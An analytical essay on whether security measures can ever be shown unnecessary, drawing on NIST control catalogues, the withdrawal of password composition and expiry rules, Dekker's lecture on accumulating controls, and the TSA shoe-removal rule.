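seL4, a small program at the core of an operating system, shows how the first of these can defeat even very careful work. Its developers wrote about 8,700 lines of code and 200,000 lines of proof, and researchers proved that it kept secret information from leaking. Four years later came Spectre, an attack on a shortcut in modern processors, which guess what a program will do next and start on it early. The guesses cause tiny differences in timing, and an attacker can work out secrets from them. Nobody had thought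 to require that the timing be independent of the secrets. A much humbler case is a tool for cropping pictures on Android phones, which Google introduced in 2018. In 2023, researchers found that the part of the picture that users thought they had removed was still in the file.

Incentive is the item on the list that matters most to the question of need. Böhme argues that a system may appear secure only because nobody has had a reason to attack it. Years without an attack are therefore weaker evidence that a measure is unnecessary. Incentive also makes the number of known flaws a less reliable measure of security. More people look for flaws in a popular program, so a high count may reflect the program's importance rather than poor code.

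Incentives can also provide a rough measure of security. Many companies run a bug bounty, a standing offer of money to anyone who reports a flaw. If the offer is public and nobody claims it, that suggests finding a flaw costs more than the reward. Böhme calls this an economic guarantee, and he cites similar evidence from brokers who buy ways to break into phones. Two brokers' prices for a complete and lasting break-in to an Android phone or an iPhone peaked in 2019 and then stayed at $2.5 million to $3 million. A third broker later offered $20 million, which a Google security director took as a sign that defences were improving.

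Böhme proposes bounties as a way to find flaws, but a company could also use them to test whether it needs a measure. It could offer the same reward for breaking two versions of a product, one with the measure and one without. If hackers break the version without it much sooner, the measure has some effect. If they find both equally hard, a defender of the measure can no longer simply say that it would matter against a sufficiently motivated attacker, because the reward gives the motivation a monetary value. The defender could still say that a foreign government would spend more, or that the people who know how to break the product don't report flaws to companies. Those would at least be claims about particular attackers, and the company could respond by raising the reward or asking what such an attacker would want with its product.

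### Where the sides agree

None of these writers thinks anyone can prove a real system safe from all attacks. Böhme comes closest to disagreeing. He reads Herley and van Oorschot as saying that the gap between a proof and a machine is insurmountable, and argues that people can keep narrowing it by correcting the proof after each successful attack. Even he says a formal proof must end with an invitation to find new flaws.

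Both sides also agree that security researchers should stop trying to imitate physics, though for different reasons. Herley and van Oorschot regard physics as an exceptionally successful science that most others don't resemble. Spring and colleagues reply that physics isn't so exceptional, since its laws, strictly speaking, describe simplified models too. This disagreement matters little to someone deciding whether to keep a security measure.

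The two papers' agreement that people should state their assumptions matters more in practice. *Science of Security*, a set of lecture slides by Van Oorschot (2018), turns this into advice to describe outcomes that someone can observe instead of using words like "secure", and to name the specific attacks that a defence is supposed to stop. An organisation that followed this advice when listing required measures would write beside each one which attack it stops and what losses should fall as a result.

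## Control catalogues: how required measures accumulate

Many organisations take their required security measures, or *controls*, from an official catalogue. Herley argues that new attacks lead people to add measures, but that no observation can show an old one to be unnecessary. If he is right, these catalogues should gain entries from one edition to the next and rarely lose any.

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) is a good place to check whether required measures accumulate, because NIST has published this catalogue since 2005 and records what it withdraws. People usually call it SP 800-53, and the current edition is Revision 5. US federal agencies must use a minimum set of its controls, and anyone else may use it voluntarily. Its entries range from fire protection and emergency lighting to decoys for attackers. Some entries are enhancements,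 which add to another control. For example, one control covers backups, and an enhancement to it covers testing whether the backups are reliable. The counts below include both controls and enhancements.

### What became of the withdrawn controls

When NIST withdraws a control, it leaves the old number in the catalogue with a note about what happened to the contents, so the current edition also records past removals. As of December 2020, a companion volume, *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations*, listed 1,189 entries, of which 1,007 were active and 182 withdrawn.

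NIST had merged 146 of the withdrawn entries into other controls and moved 34 to new numbers, which leaves two. One dealt with internet telephony, and NIST withdrew it because agencies could treat that technology like any other. The other dealt with substitutes for missing measures, which NIST now covers in its general procedure for adapting the list. NIST did not say in any note that a control had turned out to be useless. It originally marked one entry "Complete withdrawal", but corrected this in December 2020 to say that it had merged the entry into another control.

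Some mergers shortened the list. For instance, four entries about central management became one. But when NIST withdrew the control "Public Access Protections", it distributed the contents among eight others. It also withdrew a supply chain control that had fifteen enhancements and moved most of them into a new family of controls with 27 entries.

NIST's rules allow it to drop a control outright. In a draft of Revision 4, NIST gave examples of reasons for withdrawing a control: another control has absorbed its contents, another control already does the same job, or officials judge that it no longer belongs in the catalogue. In the current edition, NIST gives the first reason in almost all its notes on withdrawn controls.

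The notes may understate how much NIST has removed. A merger can hide a deletion if the new entry keeps only part of the old one, and NIST can delete a requirement from a control that keeps its name and number. Finding these deletions requires comparing the wording. MITRE, a US research organisation, has done this for Revisions 4 and 5 and assessed how significant each change was. Still, NIST has not publicly recorded any of the 1,189 entries as unjustified, which is what Herley's argument would lead us to expect.

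The evidence of growth is more mixed. FedRAMP's *Full Rev5 Control Reference*, from the US programme that approves cloud services for federal use, counts 1,014 active entries in release 5.2.0 of the catalogue, seven more than in December 2020. No family of controls has shrunk. Three of the seven were added in release 5.2.0, in August 2025, and NIST listed no withdrawals for that release. But the total grew by less than 1% in nearly five years.

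Larger changes come with major revisions, and seven years passed between Revision 4 and Revision 5. Some of the apparent growth in Revision 5 is reorganisation. According to NIST's *The Next Generation Security and Privacy Controls*, a post announcing the revision, the agency moved privacy controls from an appendix into the main catalogue. A count of the main catalogue alone would have risen as a result, although agencies already had those controls.

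### The optional controls and the required ones

NIST sets three *baselines*, or starting lists, according to how much damage a security failure would do, so no agency has to adopt a thousand controls. The low baseline has 149 entries and the high one has 370. More than 600 active entries in the catalogue appear in none of the three, although some are in a separate privacy baseline or apply to an organisation as a whole.

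Keeping an optional entry in NIST's catalogue takes almost no effort. The catalogue includes protection against electromagnetic pulses, which most offices will never consider and a few military sites may need. NIST has little reason to delete such an entry, so its survival is weak evidence that anyone found it hard to argue against. Accumulated entries create much work only in the baselines, where agencies have to implement each entry or explain why they haven't.

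NIST lets agencies adjust their baseline, which it says helps ensure that the resulting controls are "necessary and sufficient" to manage risk. Herley separates these two claims, and an agency's break-ins can refute only the claim that its controls are sufficient.

The rules also make it easier to add controls than to remove them. NIST encourages agencies to make maximum use of the catalogue when they supplement a baseline. An agency that wants to replace a control has to explain why it couldn't implement the original and how the substitute meets the same requirement, and then accept any remaining risk. An agency may downgrade certain controls if a risk assessment supports the change and the change doesn't adversely affect the protection of security-relevant information, but a cautious official could always object that a downgrade might weaken that protection.

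Agencies have some easy ways to drop a control. An office without wireless equipment can ignore wireless controls, and NIST accepts that a control may be inappropriate if it would endanger people or interfere with the agency's work. These exceptions probably work because an agency can argue that a control doesn't suit its particular system without having to show that the control is ineffective.

### Executives, vendors and the cost of being wrong

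Martijn Dekker is the head of information security at the Dutch bank ABN AMRO. In *Uncertainty in security*, his inaugural lecture at the University of Amsterdam, he combines Herley's argument with an account of who gains and loses when a company removes a measure. He thinks security systems are ageing because unneeded measures are accumulating, and he calls this process "cyber senescence".

Dekker explains this partly by personal liability. Two recent European laws, the NIS2 directive and the financial-sector regulation DORA, can make executives personally liable for culpable security failures. Dekker expects executives in this position to be cautious. The company pays for any useless measure they keep, but they may have to answer personally for dropping a measure shortly before a break-in. An executive could therefore rationally keep a measure that she believes does nothing.

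Dekker also blames the way companies sell software. Testing and fixing a program costs money, so its maker decides when the program is secure enough to sell and issues fixes later. Customers must then install the fixes and protect themselves in the meantime, which creates a market for security products. That market depends on software being insecure and on customers being unsure how insecure it is. Dekker regards the products as useful, even essential, but doesn't expect the people who sell them to remove the underlying problem.

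Dekker's example is Citrix, whose software lets employees log in from outside the office. In December 2019 the company disclosed a flaw in the software and published temporary measures against it. A month later the Dutch cyber security centre advised organisations to switch the software off. Dekker took part in a Dutch Safety Board investigation into the affair, and says he learned there that security had become a source of revenue for the computer industry.

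One might hope to settle whether to keep a measure by calculating its value. The usual formula is

R = P × I

where R is the risk, P is the probability of an incident and I is its impact. A measure is worth keeping if it reduces R by more than it costs. Dekker replies that in security people often have too little information even to guess P or I. He accepts that the calculation can work over short periods in isolated, well-defined settings, so his disagreement with Schneier, who thought people could compare costs and benefits at least roughly, is about how often such settings occur. A bank might reasonably estimate next month's losses from stolen cards but have no idea how its risk would change over ten years if it removed one of several hundred overlapping measures.

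Despite his worry about liability, Dekker welcomes the new laws because they oblige organisations to share information with suppliers and to let testers attack their systems. These tests reduce uncertainty, but they are better at showing what to add than what to remove. A tester who gets in has found a gap, but if she fails, the company doesn't know which of its measures stopped her, or whether half of them would have been enough. To find out, it would have to switch off a measure in a copy of the system and ask her to try again.

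Dekker compares security to the octopus, which develops quickly and then deteriorates after a few years. He says natural selection favoured genes that helped the animal early in life, even if they harmed it later. Similarly, a measure that satisfies this year's auditor may become a burden in ten years. The comparison illustrates the mechanism, but his lecture includes no data on how many measures companies have tried to remove or what happened when they did.

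### Checking the lecture's figures

Dekker gives one figure for accumulation, saying that NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a separate document from SP 800-53, grew from 400 controls in its first version to about 1,200 in version 2.0. The second figure almost certainly belongs to SP 800-53. Adding the 182 withdrawn entries to FedRAMP's 1,014 active ones gives 1,196. If Dekker's figure comes from that total, he counted controls that NIST had already withdrawn as evidence that controls accumulate. The starting figure of 400 can't be checked against the current catalogue, which doesn't record when each entry was added. His claim that the number tripled is therefore unreliable.

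Dekker also calls Herley's set Y, the set of everything that will avoid bad outcomes, "undecidable", after discussing Kurt Gödel's theorem that some true mathematical statements have no proof within a given formal system. Herley's word is "untestable", and his point is about observation rather than proof. Dekker's word makes the problem sound more hopeless than it is, because a deadline can make a security claim testable but cannot help to prove a statement that is unprovable in Gödel's sense.

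### When the measure does the damage

Each additional security measure can itself fail. CrowdStrike, an American security company, makes Falcon Sensor, a program that watches computers for attacks and responds to them. It needs extensive access to each machine, and CrowdStrike updates it often, sometimes more than once a day. On 19 July 2024 (the lecture mistakenly says June), the company sent out a faulty update. About 8.5 million computers crashed and could not restart, which disrupted hotels, hospitals and harbours. Dekker calls it probably the largest computer incident in history. He also cites a 2025 failure at Cloudflare, where a faulty update to a system for managing automated visitors made websites around the world unavailable.

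These incidents show that security measures can cause serious harm, but they don't show that the measures were unnecessary. Dekker himself says CrowdStrike has good reasons to update its software often, because the updates spread information about new threats. He notes that China, Russia and Iran escaped the direct effects because they avoid American software for political reasons. They were better off without Falcon Sensor that day, but a fair comparison would also have to include all the days on which it may have stopped an attack, and nobody can observe the attacks that would have succeeded without it.

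Harm of this kind still matters for Herley's argument because it is visible and has a known cause, whereas a measure that only wastes time leaves no such evidence. A critic who can't show that a measure is unnecessary can still show that it broke 8.5 million computers. Companies can then compare the measure with a less intrusive alternative, or at least test updates on a few machines before installing them everywhere.

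### Whether growing threats explain growing lists

NIST has a simpler explanation for its catalogue's growth, which is that threats evolve quickly and organisations need new measures against them. It says it therefore based the new controls in Revision 5 on recent intelligence and data about attacks. The catalogue also has to cover more kinds of system, from supercomputers to internet-connected household devices. Dekker accepts much of this. He lists the growing complexity of computer systems as a separate cause, and points out that security frameworks now cover recovery after an attack as well as prevention.

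Spending on security doesn't show whether the measures are necessary. Dekker charts the industry's revenue to illustrate its growth, but revenue would rise whether companies were buying unnecessary products, had more computers to protect, or faced worse attacks. A more useful measure would be security spending as a share of all computing spending, compared with losses from attacks. This would still be ambiguous, since the spending might be what keeps losses low.

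The two explanations make different predictions about removal. If controls follow threats, some should disappear when the attacks they address become rare, much as companies stopped making overnight repairs once worms became scarce. None of NIST's 182 withdrawal notes mentions a threat that has gone away. This is only weak evidence against the idea that threats alone determine what is in the catalogue, because NIST writes its controls in general terms. An agency will need to control who can read its files whatever methods attackers use.

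A better test would be to trace which attack led NIST to add each control in the baselines, how often attackers have used that method since, and whether NIST relaxed the requirement when they stopped. Researchers could also examine the public reviews that NIST holds before changing a baseline, counting the proposals to add and to remove controls and recording why each one succeeded or failed. If reviewers often proposed removals and failed because they couldn't prove a control unnecessary, that would support Herley. If hardly anyone proposed a removal, the cause might be indifference, or that most agencies can ignore the controls they dislike.

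Inspectors have traditionally recorded only whether each control passes or fails, although NIST acknowledges that one or even several controls can fail without affecting the protection an organisation needs. If inspectors also recorded whether a failure had made any difference, agencies would gradually learn which controls overlap. Such records would identify candidates for removal but not settle whether to remove them, because a control that seems redundant might be a back-up that matters only in an emergency.

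Researchers could use the European laws to separate the effect of liability from the effect of threats. They could compare companies that face similar attacks, some covered by the new laws and some not, by how many measures each group adds and drops after the laws take effect. They would have to exclude the measures that the laws require. If the companies with liable executives still added more and dropped fewer, worsening attacks could not easily explain the difference.

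## Password rules: how composition and expiry requirements were withdrawn

For decades, system administrators told users to mix letters, digits and symbols in their passwords (a *composition rule*) and to change them every few months (an *expiry rule*). NIST now forbids both rules in any system that follows SP 800-63B, its guideline on logging in, which is separate from the SP 800-53 catalogue. Officials seldom withdraw such familiar security measures, and NIST did so even though no one had shown that accounts are secure without them.

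### Where the rules came from

Composition rules began as a response to real attempts to break into computers. In *Password Security*, Morris and Thompson (1979) described the password scheme they had designed for a time-sharing system, a computer that many people used remotely at once, to counter break-in attempts they had observed. They had also collected 3,289 passwords, most of them easy to guess. According to a summary by the website GeodSoft, 551 had no more than three characters, 477 had four letters, 706 had five letters of a single case and 605 had six lowercase letters. Another 492 appeared in dictionaries and similar lists. Someone trying short strings and common words would have missed only about 14% of the passwords.

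Morris and Thompson wanted security at "minimal inconvenience" to users, and anyone who preferred to run a system without passwords could do so. But Willison (2024), in *21st November 2024*, summarises an essay in which Stuart Schechter blames them for the policies that followed. Schechter complains that they invented rules, such as requiring a special character, without testing whether these would lead ordinary users to choose better passwords. He also counts one-way hashing as a mistake. Hashing stores passwords in a scrambled form that nobody can directly reverse, so a thief who steals the file can't simply read them. Administrators can't read them either, which made it much harder to see whether users' choices had improved.

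The US military had more influence on expiry rules. The Department of Defense issued a password guideline in 1985 that, according to Cryptosmith's *The Strong Password Dilemma*, modelled an attacker who guesses by systematic trial and error. Its worked example limited the attacker's chance of success to one in a million over a year. The department concluded that users should change their passwords at least annually, and that a password using only letters of one case should be nine letters long. There are 26^9 such passwords, or about 5.4 trillion, so a chance of one in a million allows 5.4 million guesses in a year, or about ten a minute. That rate seems a reasonable estimate for an attacker who had to submit each guess over a slow line.

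In his slides, Herley quotes the security researcher Eugene Spafford on the origin of password expiry. As best Spafford could find, some defence contractors had roughly calculated that their mainframe would take several months to try every possible password. Another expert quoted in the slides gives "Tradition!!" as the reason organisations make people change passwords.

NIST's guideline on electronic authentication, published in 2004 and revised in 2006, made password rules look more scientific. It estimated password strength in bits, each of which doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs. It added six bits, a 64-fold increase in guesses, if a password survived a dictionary attack. Herley found that some password measures become necessary under the assumptions in the 2006 edition, but that none of those assumptions was falsifiable and that NIST made clear they had no empirical support.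 Other bodies avoided the problem by giving no justification. The US government's computer emergency team called its password advice "tips", and OWASP, a web security organisation, called its own "best practices".

Expiry nevertheless became almost universal. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter wrote in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (2010) that nearly everyone accepted it as a basic principle of protecting a system, and that they knew of no one who had measured how much it hindered an attacker.

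### What the rules assume about attackers

A composition rule helps most against an attacker who tries every combination of characters in turn. There are about 209 billion strings of eight lowercase letters, and about 29,000 times as many if each character can be any of the 94 printable characters on a US keyboard. But an attacker who tries likely passwords first doesn't need to try them all. The rule slows this attacker only if it leads users to choose less predictable passwords.

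People have justified password expiry as a defense against two kinds of attacker. One is the Department of Defense's patient guesser, who has to start again whenever the user picks a new password. Chiasson and van Oorschot (2015), in *Quantifying the security advantage of password expiration policies*, calculated how much expiry helps against this attacker and concluded that the benefit is minor even in the best case.

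Making users learn a new random password every year barely reduces the chance that an attacker will guess one. Suppose an attacker makes enough guesses each year to have a one-in-a-million chance of finding a random password. If the user never changes it, the attacker's chance over ten years is ten in a million. If the user changes it every year, the attacker has a new one-in-a-million chance each year, which adds up to almost exactly ten in a million over ten years.

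Expiry makes a noticeable difference only when the attacker can get through a large share of the possibilities. Take an attacker who could try every possible password in exactly a year. He is certain to find one that never changes. If the user changes it every month, he covers a twelfth of the possibilities each month, and his chance of succeeding at some point in the year is

1 − (11/12)^12 ≈ 65%

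Changing the password more often lowers the attacker's chance of guessing it towards 63%, but no further. Adding one letter to a lowercase password would cut that chance to about 4%, even if the password were never changed.

This calculation doesn't apply to someone who already has the password. Cryptosmith's *Password Expiration Considered Harmful* describes the usual argument for expiry, that the old password should become useless as soon as the user changes it. Expiry won't stop an attacker who wants to do all his damage at once. It could lock out one who hopes to read somebody's email for years, but only if he can't work out the new password from the old one.

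### Guessing the new password from the old one

Zhang and colleagues tested this at the University of North Carolina, where people used one account for email, payroll and other services. Users had to change their password every three months and could not reuse an old one within a year. Each password needed at least eight characters, including a letter, a digit and a special character. The researchers obtained 51,141 hashed passwords from 10,374 defunct accounts, without the account names but with each account's passwords in the order the owner chose them.

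To compare old passwords with new ones, the researchers first had to recover them by guessing. They cracked 31,075, and kept the 7,752 accounts in which they had cracked at least one password other than the last. For each of these accounts, they gave a program one cracked password and used it to search for a later one, not necessarily the next. The program made small changes, such as raising a digit by one, moving a block of characters or replacing "s" with "$". The researchers used four-fifths of the accounts to work out which changes the program should try first, and tested it on the remaining fifth.

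The program tried sequences of up to three changes from a list of 534 and found the later password in 41% of accounts, taking less than three seconds on average for each success. This was an *offline* attack, in which the attacker can test guesses on his own machine, for instance against a file that the user has encrypted with the new password. In an *online* attack, he must submit his guesses to a server, which may lock the account after a few failures. To test online attacks, the researchers tried only single changes from a list of the 50 most successful. The program found the later password in 17% of accounts, after fewer than five guesses on average. The most successful change was replacing a 1 with a 2, and the second most successful was replacing a 2 with a 3.

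People who had made such changes before tended to make them again. Among accounts whose owners had a history of small changes, the offline success rate rose to 63%.

The 41% figure is probably too high for the university's accounts as a whole, because the researchers left out accounts whose earlier passwords they couldn't crack. Even if the attack had failed on all of those, it would still have worked on about 31% of the total. A more serious limitation is that the study measured how easily an attacker could regain access, not how many accounts attackers broke into. The researchers also had no comparable passwords from a system without expiry, so they couldn't check whether frequent changes made people choose weaker passwords in the first place.

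A defender of expiry could also use these figures to support it. The program failed to find the new password for 59% of accounts offline and 83% online, so expiry would have locked out this attacker more often than not. The benefit is real but much smaller than the one promised. The attacker's program was also fairly simple, and Zhang and colleagues said they wouldn't be surprised if other sets of changes were far better at guessing passwords.

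The researchers also found a sign that composition and expiry rules work against each other. When they ranked accounts by the estimated strength of the passwords they had cracked, the success rate was highest for the weakest fifth, at 54%, and lowest for the next fifth, at 22%, but it was between 40% and 44% for the three strongest fifths. One possible explanation is that people who have worked hard to think of a good password don't want to do it again three months later, so they change one character. If so, a stricter composition rule would make expiry less effective. The researchers said this explanation needed further tests.

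Zhang and colleagues advised against adding a rule to ban new passwords that resemble old ones. Their program could have enforced it, but they thought nobody could easily explain to a frustrated user why three successive changes from a list of 534 made a password unacceptable. Users also have other ways around expiry. The researchers repeat an anecdote about a man whose system blocked the reuse of a fixed number of his old passwords, so he kept changing his password until he could use his favourite again. They suggested abolishing expiry, perhaps in exchange for asking people to learn one much longer password, and eventually abandoning passwords altogether.

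### How users meet composition rules

The same data are also evidence about composition rules. Every password the university accepted had to contain a letter, a digit and a special character, yet the researchers cracked 61% of them using two computers that were also used for other work. The university had stored the passwords in a form that let the researchers test guesses quickly, and they cracked some only because they had already cracked another password from the same account. But if users had chosen random strings that met the rule, two computers could not have cracked anywhere near 61%.

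NIST cites the password "Password1!", which has ten characters, a capital, a digit and a symbol, so it would satisfy almost any composition rule, including the bank's rule in Herley's example. People follow such rules in predictable ways, so attackers can try passwords like this first. Many of them already appear in lists stolen from other sites.

The closest thing to evidence about harm to users comes from Florêncio, Herley and van Oorschot, who examined password policies from a company network administrator's point of view. They observed that companies with strict composition rules "appear to suffer the same fate" as companies without them. Because this is a null result, defenders of the rules can still explain it away, for instance by saying that criminals currently find it easier to trick people into revealing passwords than to guess them. In *Revisiting Password Rules*, Zhang-Kennedy,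 Chiasson and van Oorschot (2016) also questioned whether the common rules protect accounts against real attacks, and noted that experts had drawn them up to address the security concerns of an earlier time.

### A set of rules that nobody can follow

The cost of password advice becomes clearer when one person tries to follow all of it. Suppose somebody has 100 accounts and gives each a different random password of 40 bits, which means choosing it from 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, equally likely possibilities. The passwords alone contain 100 × 40 = 4,000 bits. The owner must also remember which password belongs to which account, and there are 100! ways to match them (100 × 99 × 98 and so on down to 1). The total is

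100 × 40 + log2(100!) ≈ 4,000 + 525 = 4,525 bits

Herley compares this task, an example from his 2014 paper with Florêncio and van Oorschot, to memorising the first 1,362 digits of pi. If every site also required a new password every three months, users would have to learn another 4,000 random bits each time.

The advice became impossible to follow because advisers treated every measure that is sufficient against some attack as necessary. The calculation needs no data about attackers, so nobody can reply that the attack hasn't happened yet. But it shows only that people can't follow all the rules from memory, not which rule they should drop. They could reuse passwords, choose weaker ones, or write them down. A password manager, which stores passwords and fills them in, is a version of writing them down, and it makes unique random passwords practical because people no longer have to remember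 them.

### What NIST changed

NIST reversed its advice in 2017. It wrote that verifiers, the services that check passwords, "SHOULD NOT impose other composition rules" and should not require users to change passwords "arbitrarily (e.g., periodically)". In NIST's usage, "SHOULD NOT" discourages a practice without prohibiting it, so a company could keep both rules and still claim to follow the guideline.

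The next revision removed that option. NIST released the draft of its *Digital Identity Guidelines* in August 2024 and the final version in July 2025. Verifiers that claim to conform now "SHALL NOT impose other composition rules" and "SHALL NOT require subscribers to change passwords periodically", with no exceptions. They must still force a change if there is evidence that someone else has the password.

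NIST's reasons concern how users behave and what other measures might protect them. It says that stricter composition rules greatly increase frustration and that users often get around them in ways that defeat their purpose. Very complex passwords are harder to remember, so people are more likely to write them down or store them somewhere unsafe. NIST has also explained that users who expect a password to expire soon tend to pick a weaker one, and then alter it in ways that an attacker can copy. Zhang and colleagues had measured this behaviour.

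It also says that other measures work better against modern guessing attacks, and makes several compulsory. A password must now have at least 15 characters if it is all the user needs to log in, or eight if the user also needs something else, such as a code from a phone. Verifiers must compare each new password with a *blocklist* of common and stolen ones, limit the number of failed attempts, and let people use password managers. The ban covers "other" composition rules because the blocklist itself restricts what users may choose.

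So NIST mostly moved the work from users to the people who run the systems. Not all of the new requirements have better evidence behind them than the old ones. NIST does not report, for example, that accounts with 15-character passwords suffer fewer break-ins than accounts with 12-character ones. But it does state some of the conditions its advice depends on. It warns against very large blocklists because a limit on failed attempts already stops an online attacker from making many guesses, so blocking rare passwords adds little. Its advice on password masking, the subject of Schneier's quarrel, is also conditional. NIST says verifiers should offer to show the password as the user types it, which helps when other people are unlikely to see the screen.

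### Who has followed

It is hard to say how many organisations have dropped the rules. The guideline is written for US federal services, and other organisations can ignore it. In *If your organisation still requires users to change passwords periodically*, the blogger jpluimers (March 2025) argued that organisations that still imposed either rule deserved public shaming. The blogger evidently thought the practice was still worth attacking nearly eight years after NIST first advised against it, though one angry post can't show how common the rules were.

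The 2025 wording may have more effect because a security manager whose organisation has promised to follow the current guideline now has to justify keeping expiry rather than removing it. Dekker's argument about cautious executives would then favour removal.

### Removal without refutation

None of the research, including the North Carolina study, tried to show that an account without these rules was secure, so nobody refuted the claim that the rules are necessary. An advocate of expiry can still describe an intruder who steals a password, leaves no trace, and can't guess its replacement. NIST's exception doesn't cover this case, because a verifier has to detect the theft before it can force a change.

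Researchers could test the prediction about users on which each rule depended. Expiry locks out an intruder only if people choose new passwords that he can't work out from the old ones, and many people didn't. Composition rules hinder a clever guesser only if they make passwords unpredictable, and people chose "Password1!". These findings show that the rules provide less protection than their advocates expected, while having to think of new passwords is an obvious burden on users. NIST could also point to substitutes that are easier for users. Together, these reasons justified removing the rules, even though each rule probably still stops an occasional attack.

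The withdrawal of password expiry doesn't contradict Herley's proof, but it counts against his broader statement that no possible observation can justify dropping a measure. Zhang and colleagues' observations helped get the expiry requirement dropped, because NIST was willing to act on evidence that fell short of refutation. But the change was slow. The Department of Defense recommended regular password changes in 1985, and 25 years passed before anyone published a large study of whether they worked. NIST took another seven years to advise against requiring them and eight more to forbid the requirement.

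## Taking shoes off at airports: what years without an attack can show

NIST withdrew its password rules partly because researchers had measured how users got around them. Airport officials have much less evidence, because hardly anyone tries to blow up an airliner. For almost nineteen years the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the US agency that screens air passengers, made most people take off their shoes at checkpoints, and during that time nobody brought down an American airliner with a shoe bomb. Supporters could credit the rule, but opponents could reply that nobody was trying. Which side those years support, if either, depends on whether the rule was in force where no attacks happened.

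### From a request to a rule and back

On 22 December 2001 a British man, Richard Reid, boarded a flight from Paris to Miami with explosives hidden in his shoes. He had trouble lighting the fuse, and passengers and crew overpowered him. According to Fortune (2026), TSA and the airlines then asked passengers to take off their shoes voluntarily. TSA made this compulsory in August 2006, more than four and a half years later, just after British authorities broke up a plot to destroy seven transatlantic airliners with liquid explosives in drinks bottles.

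TSA explained the change in two ways. When it announced the rule on 13 August, TSA (2006) said that X-raying everyone's shoes would "enhance efficiency" and end confusion among travellers, and listed it with other refinements that kept security at the same level. A later TSA web page, *All Shoes Must Be Screened*, called it an additional security measure and dated it to 10 August, when the government raised the alert level for aviation. If the point was efficiency, a year without attacks couldn't count for or against the rule, because the agency hadn't claimed that anyone would be safer. The later page does claim an improvement, and TSA supported it by saying that its officers can see on an X-ray whether someone has tampered with a shoe. A test can check that, but it can't show how often a bomber will turn up. The agency also wrote that each of its layers of security could stop a terrorist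 attack on its own, which, taken literally, leaves little reason to insist on any particular layer.

The rule did not apply to everybody. Members of PreCheck, a scheme for passengers the agency has vetted in advance, have kept their shoes on since 2013 for about $78 every five years, according to Axios' *TSA's shoe removal rule gets the boot* (2025). Stewart and Mueller reported in *Risk and economic assessment of U.S. aviation security for passenger-borne bomb attacks* (2018) that about half of all passengers were eligible for PreCheck by 2018. They also noted that European Union countries don't require passengers to remove their shoes. The magazine Reason described the United States as nearly unique in requiring it.

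On 8 July 2025 Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, ended the rule. In its announcement, *DHS to End 'Shoes-Off' Travel Policy* (2025), TSA promised shorter waits and a more pleasant journey, and said that new technology and a "multi-layered security approach" had made the change safe. Noem also wanted faster screening before the World Cup and the Olympics, according to Skift's *DHS Confirms New Airport Screening Policy*. The announcement didn't mention Europe, or the PreCheck passengers who had kept their shoes on at screening for twelve years. Officials presented the rule as replaced by better equipment, so they never had to say that it had been unnecessary.

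Bruce Schneier, who coined the term "security theater", said in *The shoes finally come off TSA's 'security theater'* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025) that bureaucrats rarely end such a rule, even if it makes no sense, because there is always a chance that something could happen.

The claim about technology could be tested without waiting for an attack, and the department's own Inspector General had been testing checkpoints with undercover investigators. On 26 August 2025, seven weeks after the rule ended, he sent Noem an urgent letter about the results. The finding was secret, but the Wall Street Journal later reported that some of TSA's full-body scanners "can't scan shoes". These dates and words come from a letter by Senator Tammy Duckworth, reproduced in full in Klint's (2026) *Senator Demands TSA Shoe Removal Return…It Still Makes No Sense*. According to CBS News' *A security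 warning, buried*, the department let only 13 people see a key finding, and TSA's leaders were not among them. The Daily Beast's *ICE Barbie Hid Report That Exposed Her Own Dangerous Blunder* reported that a spokesperson denied Noem had ignored the findings.

Duckworth demanded on 3 April 2026 that TSA bring back the shoes-off rule until it had fixed the problem and the Inspector General had verified the fix. Passengers were still keeping their shoes on then. WTOP News' *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its ‘shoes-on’ policy* (2026) described her demand as the first direct call from a lawmaker to reverse the policy.

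### The limit on liquids

The liquids rule began on 10 August 2006, when TSA banned all liquids, gels and aerosols from the cabin. Three days later it let passengers carry up to four ounces of non-prescription medicine, and after about six weeks it replaced the ban with a limit of 3.4 ounces per container. Fortune (2025) explains that the FBI and other laboratories had found the amounts that fit into a quart-size bag too small to blow up an airliner. The total ban was also straining the airlines' baggage systems, because people were checking bags just to bring their toiletries.

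Officials relaxed a measure against a serious plot within weeks, while the shoe rule lasted almost two decades. They could relax the first measure quickly because the question was how much explosive it takes to destroy an aircraft, which researchers can test in a laboratory without waiting for an attack.

The limit itself has lasted longer. Noem said in July 2025 that she was questioning it (Axios, *TSA may ease liquid size limits next, Noem says*, 2025), and in September TSA's deputy head said the agency was "looking aggressively at liquids" (Skift, *TSA Is ‘Aggressively’ Weighing Changes to Liquids Rule*, 2025). Under the previous administration, TSA had expected to keep the limit into the 2040s because every airport needed new scanners first, according to the travel blog View from the Wing's *Trump’s DHS Floats Ending TSA’s 3 Ounce Liquid Rule*. Screeners were still enforcing it in April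 2026, when Klint reported that they had confiscated Ralph Nader's hummus as a liquid.

### When a quiet year is evidence

To find out how far an observation should change somebody's mind, we can compare how probable it is under each of two hypotheses. Dividing one probability by the other gives the *likelihood ratio*:

LR = P(observation, if A is true) / P(observation, if B is true)

Someone's odds of A over B after the observation should equal their earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. If the ratio is 1, the observation should not change their odds.

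Now take two hypotheses about shoe bombs, with invented numbers. Suppose that there are plenty of shoe bombers: they would attack 0.2 times a year, or once every five years, if the rule didn't stop 95% of them. Or suppose that there are hardly any: they would attack 0.01 times a year, or once a century, and the rule makes no difference. Either way, 0.01 attacks a year get through. If attacks occur independently at a constant rate r, the probability of seeing none in n years is exp(−rn), so both hypotheses give nineteen quiet years the same probability:

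exp(−0.01 × 19) ≈ 0.83

The likelihood ratio is exactly 1. Nineteen years without an attack under the rule leave the rule's supporters and its critics where they started.

In practice the ratio needn't be exactly 1, because a rule can stop bombers by catching them or by deterring them. If screeners caught bombers, there would be arrests and confiscated shoes, so a long record without any would count against the claim that the rule works by catching them. Deterrence leaves no such evidence. When Schneier asked in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution how many terrorists the rule had caught or deterred, he answered "Probably zero". Records could confirm how many were caught, but he had to judge how many were deterred.

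The same nineteen years would be much more informative at a checkpoint without the rule. If there are plenty of shoe bombers, nothing now stands between them and the 0.2 attacks a year they would otherwise carry out, and the probability of nineteen quiet years falls to exp(−0.2 × 19), or about 2%. If there are hardly any, it is still 83%. The likelihood ratio is

exp(−0.2 × 19) / exp(−0.01 × 19) = exp(−0.19 × 19) ≈ 0.027

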